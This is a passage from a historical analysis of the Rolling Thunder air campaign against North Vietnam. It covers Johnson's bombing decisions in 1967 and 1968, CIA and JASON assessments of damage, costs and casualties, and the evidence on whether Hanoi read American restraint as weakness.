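Johnson stopped the bombing again on 8 February 1967 for Tet, the Vietnamese new year. He wrote to Ho Chi Minh that he would end the bombing and stop adding American troops in the South once he was sure that infiltration had stopped. In London, Harold Wilson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, tried to arrange talks. Johnson extended the four-day truce to about six days, but North Vietnam was moving large quantities of supplies south, and he resumed the bombing before Ho had replied. Ho rejected his terms on 15 February.

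A planning paper that McNaughton had edited before the truce shows how loosely officials could connect a resumption of bombing to Hanoi's conduct. It advised that if the United States had to start bombing again, the strikes should begin in the south and work north "as excuses appear", and it added that excuses would appear.

On 21 February the Pentagon sent the State Department a list of possible escalations for Johnson to read that night, with targets ranging from power plants to ports and river dikes. The measures he approved the next day included mining rivers and estuaries south of the 20th parallel, and strikes on the remaining power plants outside Hanoi and Haiphong and on the Thai Nguyen iron and steel works north of Hanoi. *The Air War in North Vietnam* calls this a "little" escalation. Johnson refused to mine the ports, mainly because it risked a clash with Moscow.

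Johnson told Senator Henry Jackson, who had called for more bombing, in a letter that he wanted to support American soldiers, penalize North Vietnam for breaking its agreements, and limit infiltration or make it more difficult. William Bundy told South Vietnam's head of state, Nguyen Van Thieu, that the pressure had to continue before they could expect Hanoi to change its attitude. But almost all of Johnson's advisers doubted that any damage they were willing to inflict would break Hanoi's determination.

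Cloud greatly affected how quickly the bombing escalated. Johnson had first authorised a strike on Thai Nguyen in late January, but aircraft did not hit it until 10 March. By 21 March commanders had scheduled 51 attacks on the complex but carried out only four.

At a conference on Guam on 20 and 21 March, Johnson approved attacks on Haiphong's two power plants. Bad weather forced repeated cancellations, and the first raid came on 20 April. Washington then gave final approval for raids on MiG airfields, which began on 24 April. Sharp and the Joint Chiefs had long wanted to attack all these targets.

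The last major target of the spring was a power plant about a mile north of the centre of Hanoi. Wheeler told Johnson that the purpose was to cut power to factories, ports, airfields and the national military command centre, not to turn off the lights in the cities. Aircraft struck the plant on 19 May.

On the same day, McNamara gave Johnson a memorandum that recommended stopping the bombing north of the 20th parallel. The debate continued into June. McNamara, his deputy and the secretary of the Navy preferred to concentrate the bombing on the southern part of North Vietnam. The Joint Chiefs wanted to intensify attacks around Hanoi and Haiphong, and Harold Brown favoured continuing roughly as before. In July, Johnson decided on a limited extension of the existing programme.

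That decision lasted three weeks.

### The Stennis hearings

On 9 August 1967, the day Senator Stennis's subcommittee opened its hearings on the air war, Johnson added sixteen fixed targets from the Joint Chiefs' list, six of them inside Hanoi's prohibited zone. The Pentagon Papers cover the decision under the heading "Senator Stennis Forces an Escalation". The timing makes that explanation plausible, since Johnson had just chosen a more limited programme and nothing obvious had changed in Hanoi.

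For two weeks the senators heard from Wheeler, Sharp, Air Force chief of staff General John McConnell, and other witnesses. McNamara testified last, on 25 August. The subcommittee's report condemned the administration for not following military advice. On 1 September Johnson told reporters that there was no rift over the bombing.

Meanwhile the bombing sent contradictory signals. On 11 and 12 August aircraft bombed several of the new targets in Hanoi, including the Paul Doumer Bridge. On 19 August Washington ordered Sharp to suspend attacks in the prohibited zone from the 24th until 4 September. The next day his aircraft flew 209 sorties, the most on any day of the war so far. On 7 September Washington extended the suspension indefinitely. In a month Johnson had opened the centre of Hanoi to attack and closed it again, though the North had made no visible concession.

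### Phuc Yen and the autumn of 1967

In a speech at San Antonio on 29 September, Johnson offered to stop the bombing if this would lead to productive talks and Hanoi would not take military advantage of it. North Vietnam's foreign minister rejected the offer in an interview reported on 20 October. Three days later Johnson authorised an attack on Phuc Yen, and aircraft hit it within two days.

The raid may have been a penalty for refusal, as its timing after a week of diplomacy suggests, but years of military requests also contributed to the decision. Sharp had again asked for permission to strike Phuc Yen in September and early October, with the Joint Chiefs' support.

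In November, aircraft struck a Haiphong shipyard and Bac Mai airfield, near the centre of Hanoi. Johnson still refused to shrink the prohibited zones. On 3 January 1968 he stopped all attacks within five miles of Hanoi and Haiphong, apparently because of another diplomatic effort.

### The cutback and the end

After the Tet Offensive began at the end of January 1968, the Joint Chiefs asked to reduce the protected circles to three miles around Hanoi and one and a half around Haiphong. Paul Warnke objected that this would endanger civilians, and Johnson did not approve it. Westmoreland also wanted about 200,000 more troops. Johnson asked Clark Clifford, McNamara's successor, to review the whole policy. Clifford's group disagreed about the bombing, with Wheeler firmly favouring escalation.

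Clifford apparently suggested stopping the bombing north of the 20th parallel when he sent Johnson the group's paper on 4 March. The next day Rusk had a draft announcement, with an attached argument that the timing was convenient because bad weather was about to cover much of North Vietnam. The argument did not include a prediction of negotiations. A few days later Johnson narrowly beat Senator Eugene McCarthy, an opponent of the war, in the New Hampshire primary. Later in March a group of former presidential advisers advised against further escalation and recommended greater efforts to start talks.

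Johnson announced the partial halt on 31 March and said he would not run for re-election. The day before, the State Department had told American ambassadors in allied countries that Hanoi was unlikely to respond. Planners had discussed the 20th parallel as the limit, but American aircraft soon stopped bombing north of the 19th. Hanoi agreed to talk, which most officials had not expected.

The talks opened in Paris in May. On 31 October, five days before the presidential election, Johnson announced a complete halt to the bombing of North Vietnam, after the negotiators had reached an understanding that Saigon would join the talks.

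### Could an outsider have inferred a rule?

The easiest pattern to see was that between 1965 and 1967 American bombing moved north and then inwards, towards Hanoi and Haiphong. This would have helped an observer predict the next kind of target, but not when it would be bombed. It would also have misled the observer in December 1966, September 1967 and January 1968, when Johnson pulled the bombing back from the cities.

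Hanoi's diplomatic refusals may better explain when Johnson widened the target list. Three important steps came within about a week of a refusal. Johnson ordered the oil raids a day after Ronning's discouraging report, reapproved strikes on the steelworks a week after Ho's letter, and authorized strikes on Phuc Yen three days after Hanoi rejected the San Antonio offer. The raids of December 1966, the new targets of August 1967, and the quiet resumption of bombing after the 37-day pause do not fit this pattern.

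Even the three good cases are weaker than they look, because peace proposals were so common. From February to June 1966, the UN secretary-general and leaders or envoys from at least ten countries suggested terms or sounded out the two sides. Almost any escalation in those months would have followed some failed initiative.

North Vietnam's leaders also saw only the raids, not the decisions behind them. Johnson approved the attack on the Thai Nguyen steelworks seven days after Ho's letter, but aircraft did not reach the steelworks until 16 days after that. Aircraft did not attack the Haiphong power plants until 29 days after Johnson approved the attack. Unless Hanoi knew about the cancelled missions, it could easily have mistaken weather delays for hesitation and a raid on a clear day for a new decision.

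Washington's explanations made the connection even harder to see. Officials told the public that the bombing was meant to reduce infiltration. McNamara told Congress that the targets around Hanoi had less to do with infiltration and that attacking Haiphong's oil might bring China into the war. By that reasoning, Haiphong's safety depended mainly on how China might react and where the supply routes ran, so Hanoi's leaders had little reason to think they could protect the port by changing their policy.

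A careful observer could probably have concluded that the bombing would keep moving towards the cities, with interruptions, and that Johnson would be very reluctant to mine the ports. Hanoi could have used that to decide how to disperse fuel and where to place anti-aircraft guns, but not to work out which concession, short of giving up the war in the South, would have kept the next power plant from being bombed.

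## What did the bombing destroy, and why did the war effort continue?

By the end of 1967 American aircraft had put most of North Vietnam's modern industry out of action and left the country with about a third of its electric power capacity. Yet more supplies were moving south than before, because the factories and power plants had contributed little to the fighting in the South, and the trucks, boats and crossings the supply effort depended on were easy to replace. The oil campaign of 1966 is the best test of what bombing could do, because officials wrote down beforehand what they expected it to achieve.

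### The oil campaign

In March 1966 the Joint Chiefs called attacking oil the "highest priority action not yet approved" and predicted that it would directly cut infiltration. *The Air War in North Vietnam* also records Sharp's forecast in early June that the strikes would make it harder to unload tankers and disperse fuel, temporarily halt the flow to the dispersed sites, and perhaps limit the use of trucks.

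Haiphong and Hanoi had most of North Vietnam's bulk petroleum storage before the strikes, with room for 116,000 of about 190,000 tons, according to the CIA's *Effect of Destruction of North Vietnamese Petroleum Storage Facilities on the War*. But on 8 June the agency estimated that losing the big tanks would not stop North Vietnam from supporting the war. The country would have to switch to another supply system, which would be expensive and hurt the civilian economy, but infiltration could continue.

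The raids of 29 June appeared to have destroyed all of the Hanoi tank farm and about 80 per cent of the Haiphong depot, with the loss of one aircraft. The CIA's *The Effects of Bombing Petroleum Storage Terminals in North Vietnam* (1966), dated 10 July, stated that the raids had made the war more difficult and costly for the North. Two weeks later, the CIA's *An Appraisal of the Bombing of North Vietnam* (1966) also reported record losses of trucks, ferries and railway stock. By the end of July, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) estimated that the bombing had destroyed 70 per cent of the large bulk storage but only 7 per cent of the known dispersed storage. The North could still store about 75,000 tons of fuel, comfortably more than it needed.

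After that there was little left to hit. The CIA's *The Effectiveness of the Rolling Thunder Program in North Vietnam*, which gives the agency's judgments as of 3 November 1966, lists the fuel storage capacity at each depot before and after the strikes. Four strikes on Hanoi and Haiphong caused almost nine-tenths of the capacity loss from late June to late October, or about 16,700 tons per strike. The other 55 strikes destroyed about 150 tons each on average. Twelve of them hit Vinh without reducing its remaining capacity.

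North Vietnam had started preparing in the summer of 1965. It imported extra fuel, built small underground tanks, and stored drums along the roads and near the users. After the raids wrecked Haiphong's oil docks, tankers waited offshore and unloaded into barges, usually at night. The barges carried the fuel along inland waterways to hundreds of hidden sites. More fuel came overland from China, and smaller Soviet tankers brought some from the Soviet Far East.

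In September the CIA and DIA jointly reported "no evidence yet of any shortage" of oil in North Vietnam. Recent imports and existing stocks were enough for necessary operations. McNamara complained to the Air Force and Navy about the gap between their forecasts and the results. In January 1967 he told senators that oil imports were probably about as high as they would have been if the Haiphong docks had never been hit.

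### The JASON study

A group of scientists had reached a similar conclusion at the end of August 1966. They worked under JASON, the division of the Institute for Defense Analyses that brought in outside scholars for special studies. The institute did research for the Pentagon. In April, McNamara had accepted an offer from four government advisers, George Kistiakowsky and Carl Kaysen of Harvard and Jerome Wiesner and Jerrold Zacharias of MIT, to spend the summer on technical problems of the war. The group grew to 67 people, including 20 of the institute's staff. It met in Wellesley, Massachusetts, on 13 June for ten days of briefings by Pentagon, CIA, State Department and White House officials, and then split into four teams.

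The scientists relied heavily on government intelligence. They compared the bombing damage with the aid coming in, and the transport network's capacity with the supplies the forces in the South needed. Intelligence analysts put the measurable damage at about $86 million by mid-July 1966. In 1965 alone, North Vietnam had received an estimated $250–400 million in Soviet and Chinese aid. The scientists concluded that the bombing had produced "no measurable direct effect" on Hanoi's ability to support the war in the South at its current level.

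According to the 1966 JASON study, political restrictions had made the bombing less effective but did not explain the whole result. North Vietnam was mostly a country of subsistence farmers, and its few factories made little of military value. It contributed to the war mainly by supplying soldiers and serving as a "logistic funnel" for foreign weapons, which took up only a small part of its transport capacity.

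The study also found that the bombing had no tangible effect on Hanoi's will. According to the scientists, planners had ignored a well-documented tendency for people under direct attack to rally behind their government and find ways to protect themselves. The evidence for this finding was weaker than the evidence on supplies, because the scientists could draw on historical precedent and Hanoi's visible conduct but knew little about what its leaders said to one another. They considered it equally logical that the fighting in the South and allied support mattered more to those leaders than the bombing did, but they did not present this as proven.

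Their most useful criticism was that analysts counted the damage in the North in one set of reports and assessed the war in the South in another, and nobody systematically connected the two. The government therefore had no adequate basis for predicting how much bombing would change Hanoi's policy, or whether any feasible amount would. The planners of 1964 had not established such a basis either.

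The scientists instead proposed a barrier of mines and sensors across the infiltration routes near the southern edge of the demilitarised zone and in Laos. Aircraft would lay a minefield about 100 kilometres long and 5 kilometres deep against people on foot. Acoustic sensors would detect exploding mines and passing trucks, patrol planes would monitor the signals around the clock, and other aircraft would bomb the targets detected. The system would need about 20 million small mines and 10,000 cluster bombs a month and cost about $800 million a year. The scientists foresaw a continuing "battle of the barrier", and expected the North Vietnamese to learn to get past the first version, possibly quite soon.

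Roger Fisher of Harvard Law School had suggested a barrier to McNaughton in January, and McNamara had asked the group to consider a "fence", so the group did not arrive at the idea independently. Sharp called the barrier impractical, but McNamara appointed a general to run the project on 15 September. In October McNamara advised Johnson to level off the bombing, arguing that even 5,000 extra sorties a month against the supply routes would no longer have a significant effect on the war.

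### Was oil a fair test?

The Joint Chiefs replied to McNamara the same day, 14 October. They wrote that by increasing the pressure slowly, Washington had given up the shock of heavy early attacks and allowed the enemy "time to adjust". They wanted permission to attack power plants, the steelworks, parts of the ports, canal locks and the remaining oil depots.

Sharp had already applied this argument to oil. On 24 July he asked to strike the fuel stores at the Phuc Yen and Kep airfields and the means of importing fuel at Haiphong, including docks, dredges and foreign ships in the harbour. Washington allowed almost none of it, so McNamara exaggerated when he told the senators that the United States had carried out "in effect, an unrestricted bombing campaign against petroleum". In late October the two airfield depots still had 42 per cent of the remaining capacity at the listed sites, and the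 port was open. The campaign had tested attacks on stored fuel much more thoroughly than attacks on fuel imports. CIA analysts had added a warning to their study before the raids that a strong and successful interdiction campaign against the stocks would change some of their estimates.

The strikes that Johnson approved failed to produce the useful results that Sharp and the Joint Chiefs had predicted. Both were right, however, that these strikes did not test a full interdiction plan. The JASON scientists estimated that trucks in Laos used less than 5 per cent of North Vietnam's oil, and that communist forces in South Vietnam needed none from the North. If Hanoi gave those trucks priority, oil imports would have had to fall by more than nine-tenths before the trucks ran out of fuel. The true margin was smaller, because trucks and boats inside North Vietnam also used fuel to carry supplies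 towards the border, but it was still large enough to make bombing oil supplies a poor way of stopping the war in the South.

### The damage by the end of 1967

In 1967 Johnson approved many of the targets the military had requested. The CIA's *An Assessment of the Rolling Thunder Program Through December 1967* (1968) gives the following figures for damage and the total weight of goods North Vietnam's transport system carried.

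| | 1964 | 1965 | 1966 | 1967 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economic damage (million dollars) | – | 36.2 | 93.3 | 158.1 |
| Military damage (million dollars) | – | 32.7 | 20.3 | 78.1 |
| Goods carried (million tons) | 18.7 | 19.7 | 20.2 | 16.2 |

The bombing did almost $420 million of damage in total, more than half of it in 1967. Electrical generating capacity fell to 20 per cent of its pre-war level between June and October 1967 and recovered to 35 per cent by December. The Thai Nguyen steelworks and the Haiphong cement plant had stopped working. Damage to transport equipment and facilities came to nearly $60 million in 1967, about half the transport total for the whole campaign.

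The CIA attributed the fall in goods carried in 1967 mainly to the closed factories, which no longer needed coal and other raw materials, rather than to interdiction. The transport system could move more supplies at the end of 1967 than at any time since the bombing began. Supplies for the war in the South reached record levels. Imports through Haiphong also reached a record in the first quarter of 1968, according to the CIA's *An Appraisal of the Bombing of North Vietnam*.

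More soldiers also went south. A second JASON study, in December 1967, put the number at more than 86,000 for 1966. The CIA thought infiltration had roughly tripled that year.

The damage totals include only losses that analysts could price. The analysts relied on aerial photographs and on pilots' reports, which they adjusted downward for exaggeration and double counting. Infiltration was even harder to measure. SEACABIN, a study that the Joint Staff and the Pentagon's International Security Affairs office finished in late 1967, estimated that detecting an increase took four to six months. It judged the intelligence too uncertain to show whether the bombing had set an upper limit on Hanoi's support for the war, but it also judged that the bombing had made sustained large operations in the South harder.

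Infiltration rose during the bombing, so any limit the bombing imposed was above what Hanoi needed to expand the war. Infiltration might still have risen faster without the bombing.

### How North Vietnam kept going

Repair crews often made temporary fixes instead of rebuilding what the bombs had destroyed. The CIA estimated in 1966 that permanently replacing all the damaged bridges would cost $16.2 million. North Vietnam had kept most traffic moving by spending about $2.5 million on temporary repairs and bypasses.

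Work camps along the routes kept labour and materials ready before the raids. At river crossings, crews built several fords, ferries or culverts instead of one new bridge. They also strung steel cables across rivers, laid a removable deck on them at night, and took it away at dawn so that pilots saw only the cables. American photographs showed 38 of these cable bridges by late 1966. In the suburbs of Hanoi and Haiphong, crews were building bypasses next to railway bridges that had not yet been bombed.

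Imports replaced much of the lost equipment. North Vietnam began 1966 with about 11,500 cargo trucks. Over the next nine months it lost about 3,200 to air attack and ordinary wear and imported about 3,200, so its fleet stayed the same size. Pilots reported destroying 2,700 boats in that period, but the number in use in the south did not appear to fall, because local builders could make many of the small ones.

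Factories used mobile generators and extra shifts when power ran short, and farmers got imported diesel generators for their irrigation pumps. The government moved workshops and light industry out of the cities. The move slowed production because some plants tried to operate at two sites at once and workers did not always want to leave. About half of Hanoi's population had moved out by August 1966, although many people came back at night to shop or work.

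The CIA's *The Pros and Cons of the Bombing of North Vietnam* estimated that the air strikes tied up 600,000 to 700,000 people. This figure overstates the loss to the economy because many of them worked only part-time, including some 150,000 in civil defence. The agency's November 1966 memorandum put the total drain at 400,000 to 425,000 people, about 5 per cent of the civilian labour force. That total covers army call-ups, full-time war work and casualties, not all of which resulted from the bombing. Population growth and underemployed farm workers supplied much of the extra labour.

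China sent between 25,000 and 45,000 support troops to build and repair transport links. The Soviet Union provided more than 80 per cent of the two countries' military aid, including 20 missile battalions and nearly 1,200 anti-aircraft guns in 1965. The oil strikes helped Hanoi get more aid. Ho Chi Minh cited the American escalation in a major appeal to China on 17 July 1966.

By late 1967, according to the second JASON study, North Vietnam's allies had given it almost $600 million in economic aid and $1 billion in military aid since the bombing began. The bombing had by then caused about $370 million in damage. This comparison overstates how well off the North was, because anti-aircraft missiles do not replace power plants and the North would have needed fewer missiles without the bombing.

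The Pentagon's Systems Analysis office made a better comparison in January 1968, which *The Air War in North Vietnam* reprints. It counted only economic aid above the earlier average, which came to $490 million over three years. Losses totaled $458 million, with $294 million in lost production and $164 million in destroyed plants, bridges and other capital. By these figures, aid from North Vietnam's allies slightly more than covered the economic loss. People probably had fewer textiles and other consumer goods, but average food intake had hardly changed, from 1,910 calories a day in 1963 to 1,880 in 1967.

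The forces in the South also needed very little from outside. In designing their barrier, the JASON scientists assumed that trucks would bring at most about 180 tons a day down the infiltration routes. That is roughly 66,000 tons a year, or a third of 1 per cent of the goods that North Vietnam's transport system carried in 1966. Bombing could destroy a large share of the system's capacity and still leave enough to supply the forces in the South. McNamara told Johnson in October 1966 that the road network would be adequate even if it lost a third of its capacity and the fighting in the South doubled.

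### What a dollar of damage cost

The CIA estimated the direct American cost of bombing the North in the first nine months of 1966 at $830 million. Lost aircraft accounted for $480 million, flying the missions for $200 million, and bombs and other munitions for $150 million. The bombing did about $95 million of damage, so each dollar of damage cost the United States about $8.70, up from $6.80 in 1965.

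These figures are rough. Analysts assumed the same mix of weapons as in 1965 and left out the loss of aircrew. They attributed the increase to the loss of more expensive planes, the growing number of sorties, and the fact that many of the best targets were already gone.

The average combines types of mission with very different results. Attacks on fixed targets did about $11,000 of direct damage per sortie in 1966, while armed reconnaissance did about $900. Dividing the $830 million by the number of attack sorties gives an average cost of about $14,000 per sortie. On that basis, each dollar of damage cost about $1.30 against fixed targets and $15 on armed reconnaissance. This supports the officers' complaint that Washington was sending expensive aircraft after trucks.

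However, raids on the best fixed targets cost far more than the average raid. In 1967, loss rates in attacks on heavily defended targets around Hanoi and Haiphong were up to nine times the overall rate. At nine times the 1966 losses, a sortie that did $11,000 of damage would have cost around $7 per dollar of damage, not much better than the campaign as a whole.

The ratio of cost to damage is a reason to doubt the campaign's efficiency, but the United States could have afforded such costs if the damage had stopped the war. The flow of men and supplies is the better measure of whether the campaign worked.

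### How many people the bombing killed

The CIA's wartime casualty figures include the wounded as well as the dead, but are easily mistaken for death tolls. The agency estimated 16,000 to 21,000 casualties in the first nine months of 1966, and assumed that half had died and that about three-quarters of all casualties were civilians. In August 1967, the CIA's *Effects of the Rolling Thunder Program* put civilian casualties so far at 43,000. By December, the estimate for all casualties was just under 76,000.

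If half of those casualties were deaths, the bombing had killed fewer than 38,000 people by the end of 1967, including perhaps 28,000 civilians. Thompson and Clodfelter give 50,000 to 52,000 civilian deaths. Their figures may be higher because the bombing continued for another ten months, because wartime estimates missed many deaths, or because someone mistook casualty figures for death figures.

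Nobody had counted the dead, so the CIA estimated civilian casualties from armed reconnaissance by multiplying an assumed rate of about 0.17 to 0.25 per sortie by some 57,000 sorties. Its analysts warned of an "unknown and conceivably large margin of error". Hanoi's figures were no more reliable and varied widely. In September 1965 its officials reportedly told Egyptian journalists that the bombing had already killed 40,000 people, which the CIA considered far too high. But in May 1966 the North Vietnamese Red Cross listed only 239 civilian casualties since the end of January, while implying that there were many more.

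The CIA's breakdown also suggests that the White House focused on the wrong strikes when it tried to limit civilian casualties. Of the 11,000 to 16,000 casualties the CIA estimated for those nine months of 1966, only about 1,000 came from attacks on the fixed targets that Johnson's advisers carefully checked. The rest came from armed reconnaissance, in which pilots chose what to hit.

### Damage and Hanoi's will

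The bombing was also meant to convince Hanoi's leaders that the war was not worth the losses. In November 1966 the CIA found no sign of this. It thought the threat of further escalation might put "a certain worrisome pressure" on them, but it expected no move towards a settlement in the short term. The first raids had produced a surge of patriotism in the North, and people there seemed more willing to support the war in the South. By August 1967 the agency saw some signs of war-weariness, but no reports of open opposition. Its evidence came largely from the North Vietnamese press and from diplomats and other visitors, who were unlikely to hear much dissent in a police state.

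In April 1965 American officials agreed to spare North Vietnam's industry, believing its leaders would negotiate to save it. Hanoi did not negotiate in the next two years, while most of that industry was still standing. In January 1967 the CIA predicted that destroying twenty modern plants would undo a decade of development but would not by itself bring Hanoi to negotiate. American aircraft effectively shut down most of the North's modern industry that year, and the CIA saw no significant weakening in the regime's apparent resolve.

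The North's leaders had already put the war ahead of industrial growth. According to a captured document, the party's Central Committee decided in 1965 to postpone developing heavy industry until the war was over.

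## Did Hanoi read the restraint as weakness?

North Vietnam's leaders knew that the American bombing had limits, and they doubted that the Americans would keep fighting for as long as North Vietnam would. It is much less certain that the limits caused this doubt. The claim that restraint looked like weakness has three parts: Hanoi noticed the limits, inferred weak will from them, and changed its decisions as a result. The evidence is strong for the first part and mixed for the second, and very little evidence connects the limits on targets to any particular decision.

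The claim that Hanoi read the restraint as weakness has come most often from American officers. Sharp believed it, and Parks writes without qualification that to the North Vietnamese gradualism "manifested a lack of will" and that they concluded they were the more patient side. He gives no Vietnamese source. He shows that North Vietnamese gunners and missile crews exploited the American rules, but they could have done so whether or not they thought the Americans lacked will.

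The Vietnamese testimony closest to this view appeared thirteen years after Parks's article. Bui Tin, a former colonel on North Vietnam's general staff, told Young (1995), in *How North Vietnam Won The War*, that Johnson had widened the bombing so slowly that "it didn't worry us". He said Hanoi had plenty of time to prepare other routes and facilities. This concerns time more than will, since the slow pace made the damage easier to absorb. He had also noticed the limits, because he said American commanders seemed to have their hands tied by politics. But he was speaking in exile, almost thirty years later, and he ran different years together. He named Jane Fonda's 1972 visit among those that had encouraged Hanoi's leaders.

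Bui Tin was recalling events later in his interview, and much of what American officials and historians have written about Hanoi's motives is inferred from outside. The party's papers from the time and diplomats' reports from the same period of what its leaders told them deserve the most weight, although those leaders had reasons to sound confident in front of foreigners and their own followers.

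### Hanoi knew the limits and prepared for worse

Washington told Hanoi that its aims were limited. In June 1964 Blair Seaborn, the Canadian diplomat who carried American messages to Hanoi, said that the United States did not want to overthrow the government there or keep bases in South Vietnam. On 4 March 1965, two days after the first Rolling Thunder raid, he read an army liaison officer, Colonel Ha Van Lau, the assurances that American diplomats had just given the Chinese in Warsaw. Lau thought they contained nothing new, and the Chinese had already passed them on. *Settlement of the Conflict*, a Pentagon Papers volume on the secret diplomacy, contains Seaborn's reports.

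Hanoi did not rely on these assurances. In August 1964, after the American raids that followed the Gulf of Tonkin incident, Seaborn saw air-raid drills, slit trenches and brick bunkers, and heard of plans to evacuate women and children. By December the tension had gone and he saw no new digging. The government apparently adjusted its precautions to the danger it perceived.

The party's Central Committee became more pessimistic once the sustained bombing began. Asselin (2005), in *Hanoi and Americanization of the War in Vietnam*, uses party documents that a state publisher in Hanoi began to release in 1998. At a special meeting on 25–27 March 1965, the committee worried that the Americans might "extend their war of aggression" from the South into the North. American aircraft had flown only a few raids by then, all far from Hanoi, but North Vietnam's leaders were already discussing an invasion.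 Asselin finds that they expected the Americans to fight savagely and that few thought the struggle would be easy.

The evacuation of Hanoi also suggests that North Vietnam's leaders expected heavier bombing. A government that trusted the Americans to spare its capital would have had little reason to accept the lost production. *Vietnam North* (Burchett, 1966) describes the relocated industries and the "confident smiles" of Ho Chi Minh, Pham Van Dong and General Vo Nguyen Giap, the defence minister. Burchett was an Australian journalist who sympathised with Hanoi, and his hosts had good reason to appear confident in front of him. Still, the evacuation is evidence that their confidence did not depend on the bombing staying light.

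In December 1965, party first secretary Le Duan told the Central Committee that the Americans planned to intensify and expand the war to recover from "defeat and stalemate", but he still argued for fighting on (Le Duan, 1965, *Speech Given by Party First Secretary Le Duan to the 12th Plenum*).

### Nerve and staying power

"Weak will" can mean that the Americans would not dare to hit harder, or that they would eventually tire and leave. Parks does not distinguish between the two. Le Duan's speech is hard to reconcile with a belief that the Americans were afraid to escalate, but he clearly thought they could be made to give up.

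On 18 June 1964, before the bombing began, Seaborn delivered the American warning to Pham Van Dong and told him that Washington saw its commitment to Saigon as part of a worldwide struggle against guerrilla subversion. Dong laughed and said he appreciated the problem. He agreed that an American defeat would probably start a chain reaction far beyond Vietnam, but said the stakes were just as high for the National Liberation Front and its supporters. He said Westerners could not understand the people's will to resist, which "has astonished us too".

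Seaborn came away thinking that Hanoi's leaders were not yet convinced the Americans would really bomb the North, and were completely sure that no level of military action would bring the Americans success in the South. He warned Ottawa that he had spent only three days in a very closed society. But if he was right, Hanoi's doubts about American resolve and prospects predated Rolling Thunder's target lists by at least eight months.

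At the second meeting, on 13 August, Dong was furious about the American raids of the previous week. (Some accounts give the date as 15 August, which is probably the date of one of Seaborn's telegrams.) He said that Washington had reached an impasse in the South and was carrying the war north to find a way out, and that Johnson also had to outdo his Republican opponent in the coming election. He no longer doubted that the Americans would bomb. He expected more attacks and explained the bombing as a sign that the Americans were losing.

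The strongest contemporary evidence that Hanoi read the restraint as weakness comes from Seaborn, who reported after his visit of March 1965 that the air strikes did not seriously worry Hanoi. Its leaders apparently saw them as a limited attempt to improve the American position at a conference, and believed Washington badly wanted one because it knew it had lost the war. They therefore saw an advantage in waiting. A conference could deprive them of a complete victory, as they believed the Geneva conference had in 1954.

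The small scale of the strikes was part of this reasoning, as Parks would expect. But Seaborn had not heard it from anyone senior. Dong had been "too busy" to see him, though he had found time for another diplomat's farewell call, and Seaborn relied on Lau and East European diplomats. Rolling Thunder then consisted of one day's raids. The reasoning also rested mainly on the collapse of the government in Saigon, which heavier raids would not have hidden. If Hanoi really was this relaxed in early March, the mood seems not to have lasted, since the Central Committee feared an invasion less than three weeks later.

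Le Duan made a similar argument that autumn, but he based it on American escalation, which he took as a sign that the previous level of force had not worked. In a November letter to the party's southern leadership, collected in *Thu Vao Nam*, Le Duan (1965) wrote that the Americans had to send thousands more troops because they had failed in the "special war", which they had fought through advisers and the South Vietnamese army. He added that they had also "failed heavily" in their attacks on the North.

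He was writing to encourage people who were about to face those troops, so he may have sounded surer than he was. Even so, his letter is a problem for the argument that Hanoi read the restraint as weakness. If Hanoi's leader could take both light bombing and a large army as signs of American failure, it is hard to say what, other than winning, would have made Washington look strong to him.

American intelligence analysts came to a similar view from outside. *Trial by Force*, part of a State Department review of its intelligence bureau's writing on the war, reports that in July 1965 the bureau judged that the Viet Cong still felt they were in a position of strength. The bureau attributed this to the weakness and instability of the Saigon government and the large forces the Viet Cong had not yet used, and did not list the limits on the bombing as a reason.

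When Bui Tin explained why Hanoi expected to outlast the Americans, he talked mostly about events inside the United States. He said the leadership listened to the world news on the radio at nine every morning to follow the growth of the antiwar movement, and that visits by American critics of the war helped it to hold on after setbacks. He attributed to General Nguyen Chi Thanh, Hanoi's senior commander in the South, the saying that "America is wealthy but not resolute", an opinion that someone following the news in Hanoi could have formed from American politics alone.

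### Did Hanoi credit China?

Hanoi's leaders could also have read the restraint as caution about a wider war, which is largely what it was. Dong had encouraged this caution. In June 1964 he reminded Seaborn that North Vietnam was "un des pays socialistes" (one of the socialist countries) and that its people would rise up if the war came north. In August he said outright that the socialist countries would help North Vietnam and that the war would spread to all of Southeast Asia. He would naturally have believed that these threats helped keep American aircraft away from Haiphong.

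Hanoi may have thought the United States held back because it feared China. This is inference, but it is at least as plausible as the view that Hanoi saw the restraint as weakness. Hanoi could have believed that the United States feared China and was still very determined about South Vietnam.

Le Duan was privately less sure of his allies than Dong had sounded. He told the Central Committee in December 1965 that the prospect of joint action by the communist countries was "very dim", because the quarrel between Moscow and Beijing was now worse than under Khrushchev. He would not have wanted Washington to know this, since American fear of a united communist response was protecting Hanoi and Haiphong.

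### Replies to Washington

Hanoi's diplomacy does not fit neatly with the idea that American weakness made it bold. If that were so, Hanoi should have been unyielding from the start and more so as the restraint became obvious. On 22 December 1964 and again in January 1965, French officials asked Mai Van Bo, Hanoi's representative in Paris, whether Hanoi would help guarantee a neutral, independent South Vietnam, whether it would stop subversion there, and whether it would accept stronger international supervision. Bo showed considerable interest in the guarantee and the supervision. He was embarrassed and evasive about subversion, since promising to stop it would have meant admitting it.

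On 3 March, the day after the first Rolling Thunder raid, Bo told the French that Hanoi had earlier been ready to consider some kind of negotiation, but that American actions had changed the situation. The State Department's intelligence bureau likewise thought that Hanoi had put out feelers before the bombing partly to prevent it, and afterwards refused to talk under duress. The prospect of bombing seems to have produced more diplomatic interest than the bombing did. That interest was limited, however, because Bo had avoided the question that mattered most to Washington.

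On 8 April Pham Van Dong set out the Four Points that became Hanoi's official terms:

- recognition of Vietnam's independence and unity, with a unilateral American withdrawal and an unconditional end to military operations;
- American respect for the Geneva agreement of 1954;
- a settlement in the South on the programme of the southern revolutionaries, without outside interference;
- no foreign interference in peaceful reunification.

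He had given Seaborn much the same terms the previous June: American withdrawal, neutrality for the South, a role for the Front in deciding the South's future, and eventual reunification. The bombing had not softened these terms or made them noticeably harsher.

Asselin thinks the Four Points were meant to show an "apparent" readiness to negotiate while the party relied on fighting. That fits most of what followed. When Seaborn asked the new foreign minister, Nguyen Duy Trinh, in early June whether the points were conditions for talks, possible results of talks or ultimate goals, Trinh was deliberately vague. But on 18 May, as the bombing resumed after the five-day pause, Bo had given the French foreign ministry a softer version. He called the points the "best basis" for a settlement and suggested that the timing of an American withdrawal could depend on the negotiations. He said the Americans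 should have a way out and that the proposal humiliated no one.

Hanoi publicly scorned that pause. Its English-language radio called the halt a "worn out trick of deceit and threats", and on 18 May the foreign ministry said it was meant to prepare the way for new acts of war. These statements were propaganda, but they presented the pause as cunning and menacing, not as a loss of nerve.

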